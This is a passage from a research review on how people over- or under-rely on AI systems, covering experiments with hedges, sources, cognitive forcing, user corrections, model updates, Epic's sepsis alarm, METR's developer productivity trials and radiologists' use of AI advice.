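People also tended to overestimate how accurate the models were, though they might have done so less with an ordinary mix of questions. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 were right only about half the time.

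In a second experiment, the researchers varied the wording and length of the explanations. People were least confident when the model said "I am not sure", more confident with "I am somewhat sure", and most confident with "I am sure". Longer explanations also raised their confidence. Long explanations typically had 64 to 115 words and short ones 24 to 34, while some answers had only the statement of confidence. The extra words didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones, which they did in 54 percent of pairs with long explanations and 57 percent with none.

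Steyvers and colleagues then used the judgments they had already collected to estimate what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence. They selected the judgments in which the two happened to match, such as when an uncertain phrase accompanied low confidence or a confident phrase accompanied high confidence. In this selection, people's estimates were better calibrated and distinguished right from wrong answers better than with the usual explanations.

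But when people overruled the models on the multiple-choice questions, their own answers were no more accurate. They were right 33 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent for the models on the same questions. Recognizing a doubtful answer helps only if a person knows a better one or can find it.

### "I'm not sure, but"

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions, using any resources they liked. One group had no AI. The other three saw answers from a fictional search engine, adapted from Microsoft's Copilot, which were right half the time. For one of these groups, none of the answers were hedged. For another, half began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", and for the third, half began with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems like".

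People who saw plain answers were right 64 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for people who saw first-person hedges. People who saw impersonal hedges were right 68 percent of the time, but the difference from plain answers could be due to chance. People without AI did best, at 74 percent. Nearly all of them said they had searched the internet, which few people with access to the AI did.

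The next table separates the two kinds of mistake. It shows how often people were right after answers with and without a hedge. The researchers describe this analysis as exploratory.

| Hedge | AI right, no hedge | AI right, hedge | AI wrong, no hedge | AI wrong, hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 92.2% | 89.2% | 43.6% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal | 94.8% | 83.1% | 32.8% | 48.0% |

A first-person hedge reduced overreliance by about 8 points and increased underuse by 3. An impersonal hedge reduced overreliance by 15 points and increased underuse by 12. Even with a hedge, people accepted about half of the wrong answers.

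The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so the hedges were unrelated to whether an answer was wrong. This isolates the effect of the wording but doesn't show how much well-placed hedges would help. As a rough guide, the figures in the table imply that a first-person hedge improves accuracy on average if the answer has more than about a 26 percent chance of being wrong (3.0 ÷ 11.4). For an impersonal hedge, the threshold is about 43 percent. A very accurate system that hedged everything would mostly cause underuse. It might also lose users, since people who saw first-person hedges were less willing to use the search engine again.

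*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) suggests that showing uncertainty in more detail can backfire. The experiment marked uncertainty for individual tokens (words or pieces of words), for the relations an answer described, or for the whole answer. Marking tokens made people agree with the AI more often, and marking relations made them open fewer links and search the web less. The researchers worry that people treat such a display, which is itself a claim by the system, as a substitute for checking elsewhere.

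### Explanations and sources

Explanations and sources may help users more than a hedge, because users can examine them. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested whether people use them in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They asked 308 people difficult factual questions with two possible answers, and showed them answers from a fictional model called Theta, which was right half the time. Each person saw some answers with nothing added and others with an explanation, three links, or both. The explanations were real ChatGPT output, and the links came from the search engine Perplexity and led to relevant, mostly accurate pages.

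| What came with the answer | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.8% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 21.8% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 26.6% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 20.1% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong, which reduced underuse but increased overreliance. They also made people much less inclined to ask a follow-up question. Sources reduced both underuse and overreliance, though people still accepted more than two thirds of the wrong answers. That rate was high partly because the researchers had picked questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong.

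The best combination depends on how often the model is right. Theta was right 50 percent of the time, and people did slightly better with sources alone (52.6 percent right) than with both (51.5 percent). But the researchers note that leading models are far more accurate than Theta. If a model were right 90 percent of the time and people accepted and rejected answers at the same rates, they would be right about 74 percent of the time with both and 69 percent with sources alone. Accepting every answer would make them right 90 percent of the time, so underuse would be the bigger problem. Real users would probably become more trusting if they saw such a model succeed, but these experiments don't show how much more.

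Some explanations contained a clue that the answer was wrong. Theta answered one question by saying that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at 430 million, or about half. People accepted 70 percent of wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83 percent of those with consistent ones. Only three explanations contradicted themselves, and the researchers hadn't planted the contradictions, so something else about those three questions may have made people suspicious. None of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so in this experiment, unlike the one by Chen and colleagues, a contradiction always meant the answer was wrong.

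*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) also found that explanations can encourage acceptance. People judging AI-generated answers with the help of a PDF trusted the answers more, and accepted them more often, when a language model's explanation was added. Adding a tool called TopK, which presumably showed the most relevant passages, made them accept fewer. One possible reason is that readers can rely on the reasoning in an explanation but have to compare a passage with the answer themselves.

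### Sources that nobody opens

In the experiment with Theta, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link to a source, and only 45 opened at least one every time they had the chance. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link still got most questions wrong, but they gave the right answer 37 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for those who didn't open one. People who open links may be more careful in general, so opening the links may explain only part of this difference.

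Opening links can't explain the whole benefit of sources. When Theta was wrong and gave no sources, people were right 19.5 percent of the time. With sources they didn't open, they were right slightly more often, perhaps because a link's title or address contained a clue. But some participants wrote that the mere presence of a link made an answer more credible, and sources raised people's average confidence in their final answers even on questions that Theta got wrong. Fake or irrelevant links might well have done harm.

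People's own reports of whether they check sources are unreliable. In the medical experiment, participants opened a link for about a third of the AI's answers, but said they had relied on their own reading of the linked sources for about two thirds. One participant explained that they assumed an answer was right if a link's title agreed with the AI.

People still seldom check references when they use newer chatbots. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) reports that people hovered over or clicked on references less than 25 percent of the time on every platform it tested. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22 percent for hovering and 12 percent for clicking. Users were mostly satisfied, even with systems whose references were less accurate. The study doesn't show how much more accurate users would have been if they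 had checked.

A persuasive explanation may give people even less reason to check. In the experiment with Theta, people opened links slightly less often when the links came with an explanation (24 percent compared with 28 percent), though this difference could be due to chance.

### Warnings about where a model fails

People have less need to check every answer if they know which kinds of cases a model gets wrong. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tested short warnings about such weaknesses with 225 people. Participants judged whether hotel reviews were fake, classified satellite images, or identified birds. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's answers, and some saw both the answers and the warnings.

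All participants with AI help read that the AI was 90 percent accurate, but it was right on only 22 of the 30 items (73 percent). It got 19 of the 20 ordinary items right, but only 2 of 5 in one difficult category and 1 of 5 in another. The warnings appeared only on the ten difficult items and correctly gave either the model's accuracy for that type of item or how often it confused two classes.

Compared with people working alone, people who used an AI with warnings were about 14 points more accurate on reviews and 8 points more accurate on birds. The AI without warnings produced no significant improvement on either task. Neither version helped with satellite images, which people classified correctly about 90 percent of the time on their own.

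The warnings reduced overreliance most clearly when people had to distinguish two similar kinds of woodpecker. People could tell them apart when working alone, but did worse when they saw the AI's answers without a warning. With the warning, they relied on their own judgment again, which only works if they have some ability to do the task themselves. On fake reviews, the warnings made no significant difference for the items where they appeared.

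That result is surprising because a review is either genuine or fake, so if a model is right about one type of review only 20 percent of the time, the opposite of its answer is right 80 percent of the time. Someone who reversed the AI's answer whenever a warning appeared, and accepted it otherwise, would have got 26 of the 30 reviews right. The AI alone got 22 right, and the participants got fewer. They may not have worked out what the warning implied, or they may have been reluctant to follow a rule instead of their own reading of the review.

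Cabrera and colleagues think much of the benefit came from people underusing the AI less on items without a warning, since people who know where a model makes errors can rely on it more elsewhere. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. On those items, people with warnings did better than people working alone, but so did people who saw the AI's answers without any warnings. With about 25 people in each group, the study had little chance of detecting a modest difference between these two AI-assisted groups.

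These warnings also depend on someone finding the AI's weaknesses first. The researchers built the weaknesses into a simulated AI, so they knew where to put the warnings. A developer would have to find a real model's weaknesses by testing it on many types of case. Users might also take the absence of a warning as a sign that an answer is safe.

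## Experiments that let users refuse advice, adjust a system or learn of changes

A user who doubts a claim about a system needs a way to act on that doubt, such as declining its advice, adjusting its output, correcting its mistakes, or relying on the developer to improve it and tell them what changed. Researchers have tested versions of all of these, with mixed results. Making people stop and think reduced overreliance but didn't make them right more often overall. People were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm when they had a little control over it, but having to correct a system's errors may make them trust it less. In one experiment, an update made a system more accurate but left its users worse off.

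### Giving up on an algorithm, or adjusting it

Being free to refuse advice helps only if people refuse the bad advice. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that forecasters often choose a human over a statistical algorithm, even though algorithms tend to forecast more accurately. They were especially averse to the algorithm after seeing it perform, even if they had seen it beat the human. The researchers attribute this to people losing confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake.

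More experience may not correct this bias, because in the Beta model with unequal weights, people who count errors more heavily than successes can keep underrating an algorithm no matter how many forecasts they see.

By contrast, the speed-dating participants in the experiments by Yin and colleagues followed the model more after learning its record. They saw that record as a single percentage next to their own score, which was usually lower. People may forgive errors summarized this way more easily than a series of individual mistakes.

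In three studies reported in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) gave participants paid forecasting tasks and had them choose between their own forecasts and those of an algorithm that experts had built. Participants were more willing to use the imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly.

Slight adjustments can't make an algorithm's forecasts much worse. Suppose the algorithm's forecasts miss by 10 points on average and people's own forecasts miss by 20. People can move each of the algorithm's forecasts by up to 5 points. Even if every adjustment is a mistake, the average miss will rise to at most 15 points, which is still better than they would do on their own.

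But the same small amount of control might also attract people to an algorithm that forecasts worse than they do. Kocielnik and colleagues' slider made people more accepting of an email assistant that was right only half the time, although moving the slider apparently changed nothing.

### Making people think before they accept

Another approach is to interrupt people before they accept advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this with 199 US crowdworkers. Participants looked at photos of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, and chose a similar-tasting replacement with fewer. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75 percent of the meals. In the rest, it overlooked that ingredient and suggested replacing another one.

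Some people saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others used one of three "cognitive forcing" designs: they made their own choice first and could then revise it, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click a button to see it.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
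| Picked the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced overreliance, but people using them still did much worse on these meals than people without AI. The three designs didn't differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than waiting. When the researchers counted both the ingredient and its replacement, overreliance fell only from 30 to 26 percent, which could be due to chance.

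People using the designs that forced them to think caught more of the AI's errors but were right about as often overall, so they probably rejected more good suggestions. The averages imply that they picked the right ingredient in about 67 percent of the meals where the AI was right, compared with 72 percent for people who saw the suggestion immediately. At those rates, forcing people to think would improve overall accuracy only if the AI was wrong more than about 21 percent of the time. This is a rough estimate, but it suggests that an interruption that helps with a mediocre system could do harm with a very good one.

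Buçinca and colleagues describe a trade-off between reducing overreliance and pleasing users. People rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64), but they found the task no more difficult. The differences in trust (3.72 and 3.91) and in how much they wanted to use the system (3.62 and 3.78) could be due to chance. Most of the evidence for the trade-off is a correlation. People who trusted and liked the system less did better when it was wrong, but that could be because people who notice errors have a reason to dislike the system.

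When the AI was wrong, forcing designs raised the share of fully correct answers from 2 to 11 percent among people who enjoy effortful thinking, and from 3 to 6 percent among everyone else, though the smaller rise could be chance. However, both groups got much better at picking the right ingredient, so the difference between them may be limited to the harder part of the task.

### Responding to how much a user trusts the system

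A forcing design interrupts everyone, including people who already distrust the system. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tried interrupting people only when their trust was unusually high or low. Members of the public answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms. Each person did 30 problems, answering alone before seeing a simulated AI's answer and its confidence. After each problem, they learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

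Doctors' mistakes varied with their trust in the AI. They accepted 26 percent of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8 percent when it was lower. They rejected 68 percent of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40 percent otherwise.

The researchers then gave people a written argument for the AI's answer if their trust was 4 or lower, and reasons the answer might be wrong if their trust was above 8. Depending on the task, the supporting arguments reduced underuse by 13 to 31 percent when trust was low, and the reasons for doubt reduced overreliance by 10 to 23 percent when trust was high. Showing supporting arguments every time worked less well and made the doctors' decisions less accurate.

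The approach also worked with a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B, which helped two groups of 30 people with the science questions. The table covers only cases where the person and the model initially disagreed.

| | Same kind of advice every time | Advice adapted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers rejected when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong answers accepted when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
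| Correct final decisions when trust was low or high | 58.4% | 67.8% |

Some of the benefit may have come from slowing people down. In the experiments with the simulated AI, people who received a supporting argument couldn't answer for 15 seconds. In a separate test, a 10-second pause with no extra information reduced overreliance among people with high trust. Showing people with low trust a message that the AI was "thinking" did not reduce their underuse.

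Random assignment doesn't fully protect these comparisons from bias either. The researchers compared low-trust moments across groups, but the explanations could themselves change people's trust. For example, if an argument raised trust among the people who were easiest to persuade, they would no longer appear among the low-trust cases.

In practice, the system also needs a measure of how much its user trusts it. In this study, people reported their trust after every problem. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways of estimating trust from the history of right and wrong answers, but none reliably detected when it was high or low.

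High trust isn't always a mistake, though. The simulated AI was right 64 or 71 percent of the time, so there were many errors to warn people about. If a system is right 99 percent of the time, a user who trusts it completely is nearly correct, and a list of reasons for doubt would mostly mislead them. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest comparing people's trust with the system's reliability.

### A chatbot that compares trust with trustworthiness

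In *CRiDiT*, Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) built a chatbot whose software scores, from 0 to 1, how trustworthy the system is and how much the user trusts it. The trust score depends mostly on whether the user accepts each response, and partly on the user's ratings. If it exceeds the trustworthiness score by more than a small margin (0.06 to 0.08), the chatbot displays a warning to check the output carefully. If it falls short by more than that, the chatbot displays a message that the system generally performs well and the user can rely on it.

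Fifteen people used the chatbot for hiring, financial or legal tasks, producing 144 recorded steps. A hidden researcher sometimes added faults, corrections or explanations, and judged how each should affect the system's score.

Ding and colleagues set the system's initial score at 0.925, the underlying model's result on MMLU, a general test for language models. Users' scores averaged 0.658, so the software classed all 15 people as trusting the chatbot too little before they had asked it anything. This was a problem because the software was, in effect, judging users' trust against a capability claim about legal, financial and hiring work that rested on a general test score.

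The warnings seem to have had little effect. When a warning about too much trust appeared on its own, the user's trust score stayed the same on 21 of 26 steps. When the user's score roughly matched the system's and no warning appeared, it stayed the same on 19 of 29. One possible reason is that the software detected a mismatch on 103 of the 144 steps, and people learn to ignore frequent alarms. But people often didn't react to the faults either. Their trust scores stayed the same after 16 of the 25 drops in the system's score.

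Ding and colleagues also found that explanations, their planned response to too much trust, tended to make people trust the chatbot more. When trust was already too high, adding explanations raised it further on three of four steps and narrowed the gap on only one. Corrections narrowed the gap on all six steps where the researcher used them.

That success largely results from how the software calculates scores. A correction automatically raised the system's score, which closed the gap without making anyone warier. The user's own trust score rose on three of the six steps.

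The study had very few participants and a researcher chose when to step in, so its results don't show what caused any change in trust. Ding and colleagues present it as a way to find flaws in their design, and don't claim to have measured the effects of warnings or corrections.

### Users who correct the system

Users can also correct a system, and developers often want them to because the corrections can improve it. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020), Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan tested how giving corrections affects people's opinion of the system. They showed 153 crowdworkers 90 photos in three rounds, with boxes where an AI had supposedly detected faces. All the participants judged whether each result was right. About half also had to fix the errors by deleting or drawing boxes, and were told that the system would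 learn from their corrections between rounds.

In fact, the researchers had prepared all the results in advance. Everyone saw 72 correct results and 18 errors. For some people accuracy rose from 70 to 90 percent over the three rounds, for others it fell from 90 to 70, and for the rest it stayed at 80.

People who fixed errors thought the system was less accurate and trusted it less than people who only marked results as right or wrong. This was true even when the system's accuracy rose. People noticed the improvement, but it didn't detectably raise their trust. Honeycutt and colleagues suspect that fixing errors made them easier to remember. The effects were small, accounting for 3.5 percent of the variation in perceived accuracy and 4.9 percent of the variation in trust.

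The experiment changed two things at once, since the people who fixed errors also believed that the system was learning from them. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, tested the two separately with 107 people, keeping the system's accuracy at 80 percent. Believing that the system was learning made no detectable difference. People who fixed errors had a more negative view of how the system had changed, but the difference in perceived accuracy was borderline (p = 0.050), and the difference in trust was not significant.

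The abstract of the 2026 paper nevertheless states that feedback lowered both trust and perceived accuracy. The evidence from this experiment is weaker than that statement implies. The experiment is also not an independent replication, because the data for two of its four groups came from the 2020 study.

Two further experiments, with 144 crowdworkers and 94 students, used a system that classified textbook passages as history or computer science. It was right 80 percent of the time and showed the five words that most influenced each decision. Some people gave no feedback, some corrected the classifications and rated the words, and some also chose a better list of words. Feedback had no detectable effect on trust or perceived accuracy. All three groups came to believe the system was improving, though it wasn't.

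Honeycutt and colleagues think the difference comes from how subjective the feedback is. A face is either in the box or it isn't, so fixing the box corrects an obvious mistake. Choosing the most relevant words is partly a matter of opinion, and may feel more like teaching the system to think as you do.

This explanation is plausible, but the researchers didn't vary subjectivity within one experiment. The face and text tasks also differed in what people saw and how much work each correction took. Some results don't fit it very well either. Deciding whether a passage is about history is as objective as spotting a face, yet people who corrected these classifications didn't trust the system less.

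Another possibility is that people mind having to correct errors when they don't benefit from the corrections. In the forecasting studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, people adjusted forecasts they would use themselves, whereas the people drawing boxes had to fix every error and got nothing in return. Nobody has yet compared required and optional corrections in the same task. If required corrections are the problem, a vendor could still collect error reports by making them quick and voluntary.

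### Updates that break what users have learned

People who use a system for a long time may learn when to trust it, and an update can make that knowledge wrong. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) imagine a doctor using an AI that predicts which patients will return to hospital. The AI is 95 percent accurate, and after a year the doctor has learned to trust it on elderly patients. The developer then releases a version that is 98 percent accurate but makes errors on elderly patients.

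Suppose the doctor sees 1,000 patients, 200 of them elderly. The old version makes 50 errors, all on younger patients. The doctor accepts its advice on elderly patients and checks the rest, catching every error. The new version makes only 20 errors, but all are on elderly patients. If the doctor still checks only the advice on younger patients, uncaught errors rise from 0 to 20. The developer could truthfully announce that accuracy had improved from 95 to 98 percent without giving the doctor any reason to change what they check.

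Bansal and colleagues propose measuring an update's compatibility, which is the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. In this example, compatibility is 930 out of 950, or about 98 percent, but every new error affects a patient whose prediction the doctor no longer checks. Among elderly patients alone, compatibility is 90 percent. Developers therefore need to know which predictions users rely on before they can judge how disruptive an update will be.

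The researchers tested the effect of updates with a game in which crowdworkers labeled objects as defective or not. For each object, players could accept the recommendation of an AI called Marvin, or decline it and get the correct answer but earn nothing. Accepting a right recommendation earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents. Marvin was right 80 percent of the time, so accepting every recommendation earned nothing on average. To make money, players had to work out which objects Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares.

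After 75 of the 150 objects, some players got a version of Marvin that was right 85 percent of the time. A compatible update made errors only on blue squares, and on fewer of them than before. An incompatible update made errors on objects that Marvin used to get right. The table shows what a player who had learned to avoid blue squares would earn per 100 objects in the worst case, where the incompatible update makes all its errors on other objects.

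| Version and what the player does | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version, avoids blue squares | 80 | 0 | $3.20 |
| Compatible update, still avoids blue squares | 80 | 0 | $3.20 |
| Incompatible update, still avoids blue squares | 65 | 15 | $0.20 |
| Incompatible update, has learned the new errors | 85 | 0 | $3.40 |

The real players followed this pattern. Compared with players who got no update, those who got an incompatible update did worse and those who got a compatible one did better. Performance dropped after an incompatible update, then settled again as players learned the new errors. But the players saw a result after every object, while the doctor would wait up to 30 days to learn whether a patient had returned and could make many more mistakes in the meantime. This could happen even if a regulator had approved the developer's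 plan for updating the system.

Incompatible updates may be common. Bansal and colleagues trained two types of model to predict reoffending, unpaid loans and deaths in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. All six models improved, but their compatibility scores, the share of cases the old model got right that the new one also got right, ranged from 40 to 76 percent. Going from 200 examples to 5,000 is a drastic change, so updates to a mature product might be more compatible.

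Developers can reduce the problem during training. The same team's fuller paper, *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), proposes adding a penalty for new errors. Training normally minimizes a loss L, which measures how wrong the model's predictions are. The modified version minimizes

L + λD,

where D is the new model's loss on the examples that the old model got right, and λ sets how much those examples matter. With λ = 1, an error on one of them counts double. In the tests, developers could usually gain some compatibility at little cost in accuracy, but high compatibility required a larger sacrifice. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adapts this approach to individual users, which makes sense because people rely on a system in different places.

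### Correcting a claim that people have already acted on

A developer who can't avoid new errors could at least tell users where they are. Bansal and colleagues suggest explaining how a model has changed, but their experiment compared different kinds of update without comparing ways to announce them. Honeycutt and colleagues instead announced updates that never happened.

Neither these experiments nor the earlier ones with accuracy figures, descriptions and confidence scores let people act on a claim and then replaced it with a corrected one. Yin and colleagues came closest. Their participants acted on a stated accuracy for 20 cases and then saw the model's actual record, but the original figure stayed on the screen, and nobody told them it was wrong.

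Researchers could test a correction directly by telling three groups that a system is 95 percent accurate when it is 80 percent accurate, and telling a fourth group the correct figure from the start. Everyone would handle 20 cases without learning the outcomes. The first group would then see no change, the second would see the figure change to 80 percent without explanation, and the third would get a notice that the old figure was wrong. If the correction worked, the third group would, in later cases, accept right answers and catch wrong ones as often as the fourth.

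The notice might also lower trust too much. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, warning people that an AI was overconfident reduced overreliance but increased underuse. People who learn that a vendor exaggerated may also distrust the new figure, even if it is accurate.

Testing a correction to an understated claim would take longer, because researchers would first have to let people stop using the system. Those people wouldn't see a notice inside it.

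## Measurements of deployed systems against what was claimed or expected

Outside the laboratory, researchers usually can't choose which claim people hear, so they measure whether a system matches a claim or expectation that already exists. They have done this with a hospital alarm, programming tools, leading language models and a company's account of its own research. The results are often good evidence that a claim was wrong, but much weaker evidence that it changed what anybody did, because there is rarely a comparison group that heard something else.

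### A sepsis alarm that missed two thirds of cases

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which a patient's organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, which makes record-keeping software for hospitals, offers a model that repeatedly scores each patient's risk of sepsis so that staff can act sooner. For the first version, Epic reported an AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

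*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) checked this claim against 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals and found an AUC of 0.63. The table shows how alerts would match the diagnoses if every score of 6 or more triggered an alert.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 |
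| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The model flagged 18 percent of all hospital stays but missed two thirds of the sepsis cases. For every 100 patients admitted, staff would get alerts about 18. Two of those 18 would have sepsis, and the model would miss four other patients who had it.

Most of the patients the model correctly flagged got antibiotics on time anyway. Only 183 did not, so the model flagged about 38 patients for each one whose treatment it might have sped up.

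Part of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figure comes from how people measure accuracy. Wong and colleagues judged each stay by the patient's highest score before sepsis began. When they tested whether an individual score predicted sepsis within the next 4 to 24 hours, the AUC was 0.72 to 0.76, close to the bottom of Epic's range. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* examines this distinction and reports that outside tests of the first version produced AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83. The model therefore matched the best of Epic's figures in one test and did worse than chance in another, so a hospital could not have relied on any single figure to predict how well the model would work there.

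Even a correct AUC is a poor guide to how many false alarms staff will face. Suppose 7 percent of patients have sepsis, and a model flags 80 percent of them and 20 percent of the others. Out of 1,000 patients, it correctly flags 56 and wrongly flags 186, so more than three quarters of its alerts are false.

Epic's second version seems to have this problem. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Epic released it in November 2022 and replaced the fixed-weight formula with a collection of decision trees that each hospital trains on its own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covers 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, much better than Wong and colleagues found for the first version. But performance varied a lot between institutions,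 and the model produced a great many alerts, most of them still false. The researchers advise hospitals to test the model locally and find ways to silence some alerts.

Anyone who still judges the product by the 2021 result is therefore relying on an understated claim.

These studies compare the model's scores with diagnoses, so they can't show whether Epic's original figure led anyone to rely on the model too much. Hospitals commonly install such tools without testing them on their own patients. They may have trusted the developer's figure, but they may also have had nobody to do the testing, or found that a model built into their existing software was the easiest to adopt. The nurses who receive the alerts may never have heard of an AUC. If they learn that seven alerts in eight are false, they may start ignoring all of them, as Parasuraman and Riley found with other alarms. An exaggerated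 claim could then persuade a hospital to install a system that its staff underuse.

### Programmers who remembered a speedup that didn't happen

Nurses can find out whether a flagged patient has sepsis, but it is harder to tell whether a tool has saved time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, tested whether AI tools saved time for 16 experienced open-source developers in the first half of 2025, and published the results in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025).

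The developers chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, each small enough to finish in an hour or two. They estimated how long each task would take with and without AI, and the tasks were then randomly assigned to allow or forbid its use. The last column of the table shows the averages applied to a task that takes an hour without AI.

| | Effect of AI on time taken | A one-hour task with AI |
|---|---|---|
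| Developers' forecast | 24% less | 46 minutes |
| Measured result | 19% more | 71 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less | 48 minutes |

The measurement is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent more time, but even the lower bound is far from what the developers believed. Their forecast was off by 43 percentage points, and after doing the work they revised it by 4 points in the right direction.

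The developers could have stayed optimistic without ignoring the evidence. Each did about 15 tasks, roughly half of them with AI. If task times typically vary by 60 percent around their average, chance alone will often make one half take 30 percent longer than the other, so a developer could hardly notice a 19 percent slowdown. Like the participants in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, they also couldn't see how long the same task would have taken without AI. Chance errors should cancel out across 16 people, though, so chance variation can explain why the optimism persisted but not what caused it.

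The developers' mistaken belief may have come from impressive benchmark results, from colleagues, or from their own earlier use of AI. The trial couldn't show which, because METR didn't vary what the developers heard. It also couldn't show whether the belief would have led them to use AI more, because METR decided at random when they were allowed to use it.

The finding itself then became a capability claim. METR (2025) considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a much more robust takeaway than "AI slows down developers", which it suspected might not be true more generally. People who remember only the slowdown now hold an outdated belief about tools that have since improved.

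In a later study that METR (2026) published in February, developers who had also taken part in the first trial finished tasks in an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. Newly recruited developers took an estimated 4 percent less time, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. A small slowdown therefore remains possible for both groups.

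METR nevertheless thinks that AI from late 2025 probably did speed developers up, and that the true effect could be much larger among the developers and tasks missing from the study. Developers who benefit most from AI have the most reason to avoid a trial that might forbid them to use it, or to withhold the tasks they want it for. METR considered this serious enough to start redesigning the study. The 2026 figures are a better guide to what current tools can do than the 2025 figure, but they are still not a reliable measure.

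People's own estimates have risen much faster. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. These estimates are of value rather than speed, and the respondents weren't the developers in the trial, so they may not contradict the trial's results. But METR's early look at public output suggested that the highest estimates were exaggerated.

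METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey. METR suspects that they had its earlier finding in mind. If so, hearing about a measurement may have tempered their beliefs more than using the tools did. But the low estimates could also have other causes, since METR's staff may be more skeptical by temperament or do work in which AI helps less.

### Radiologists who gave AI too little weight

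Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, studied underuse of AI among professional radiologists. In their experiment, seeing an AI's predictions didn't make radiologists more accurate on average, but receiving more background information about the patient did.

Agarwal and colleagues found that the radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight when combining them with their own judgment, and wrongly treated the predictions as independent of what they had already seen.

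An example with invented numbers shows how these mistakes interact. Suppose a radiologist reads an X-ray and estimates a 25 percent chance of pneumonia, or odds of 1 to 3. The AI then reports a high risk, and such reports are nine times as common among patients with pneumonia as among those without. If the AI's report were independent of the radiologist's reading, the odds would become 9 to 3, or 75 percent. If the radiologist assumed such reports were only three times as common among patients with pneumonia, the odds would become 3 to 3, or 50 percent.

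But the AI and the radiologist have looked at the same image. If both are responding to the same shadow, part of the AI's report repeats what the radiologist already saw. After accounting for the radiologist's reading, the report is perhaps only four times as common, so the correct odds are 4 to 3, a probability of about 57 percent.

The two mistakes therefore push in opposite directions. A radiologist could give too little weight to the AI when it spots something new and too much when it repeats what they already saw, yet appear to trust it about the right amount on average. Telling radiologists that the AI is more accurate than they think would help with the first problem but could worsen the second.

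Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can overcome these mistakes, hospitals should usually give a case to either the AI or a human, rarely to a human with AI assistance. Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers, made a similar argument with the cardiologist Eric Topol in a 2025 editorial. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025) quotes him as saying, "we're stuck between distrust and dependence."

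Underweighting is a form of underuse, but this experiment doesn't show that an understated claim caused it. The researchers varied the case information radiologists received, not the description of the AI. The radiologists may have been confident in their own skill, or remembered older and worse software. To show that a weak or outdated description was the cause, researchers would have to give users different descriptions of the same tool, which neither this experiment nor METR's developer studies did.

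### Equal scores and unequal work

For language models, the most common claim is a benchmark score, and here too an accurate average can hide a weakness.

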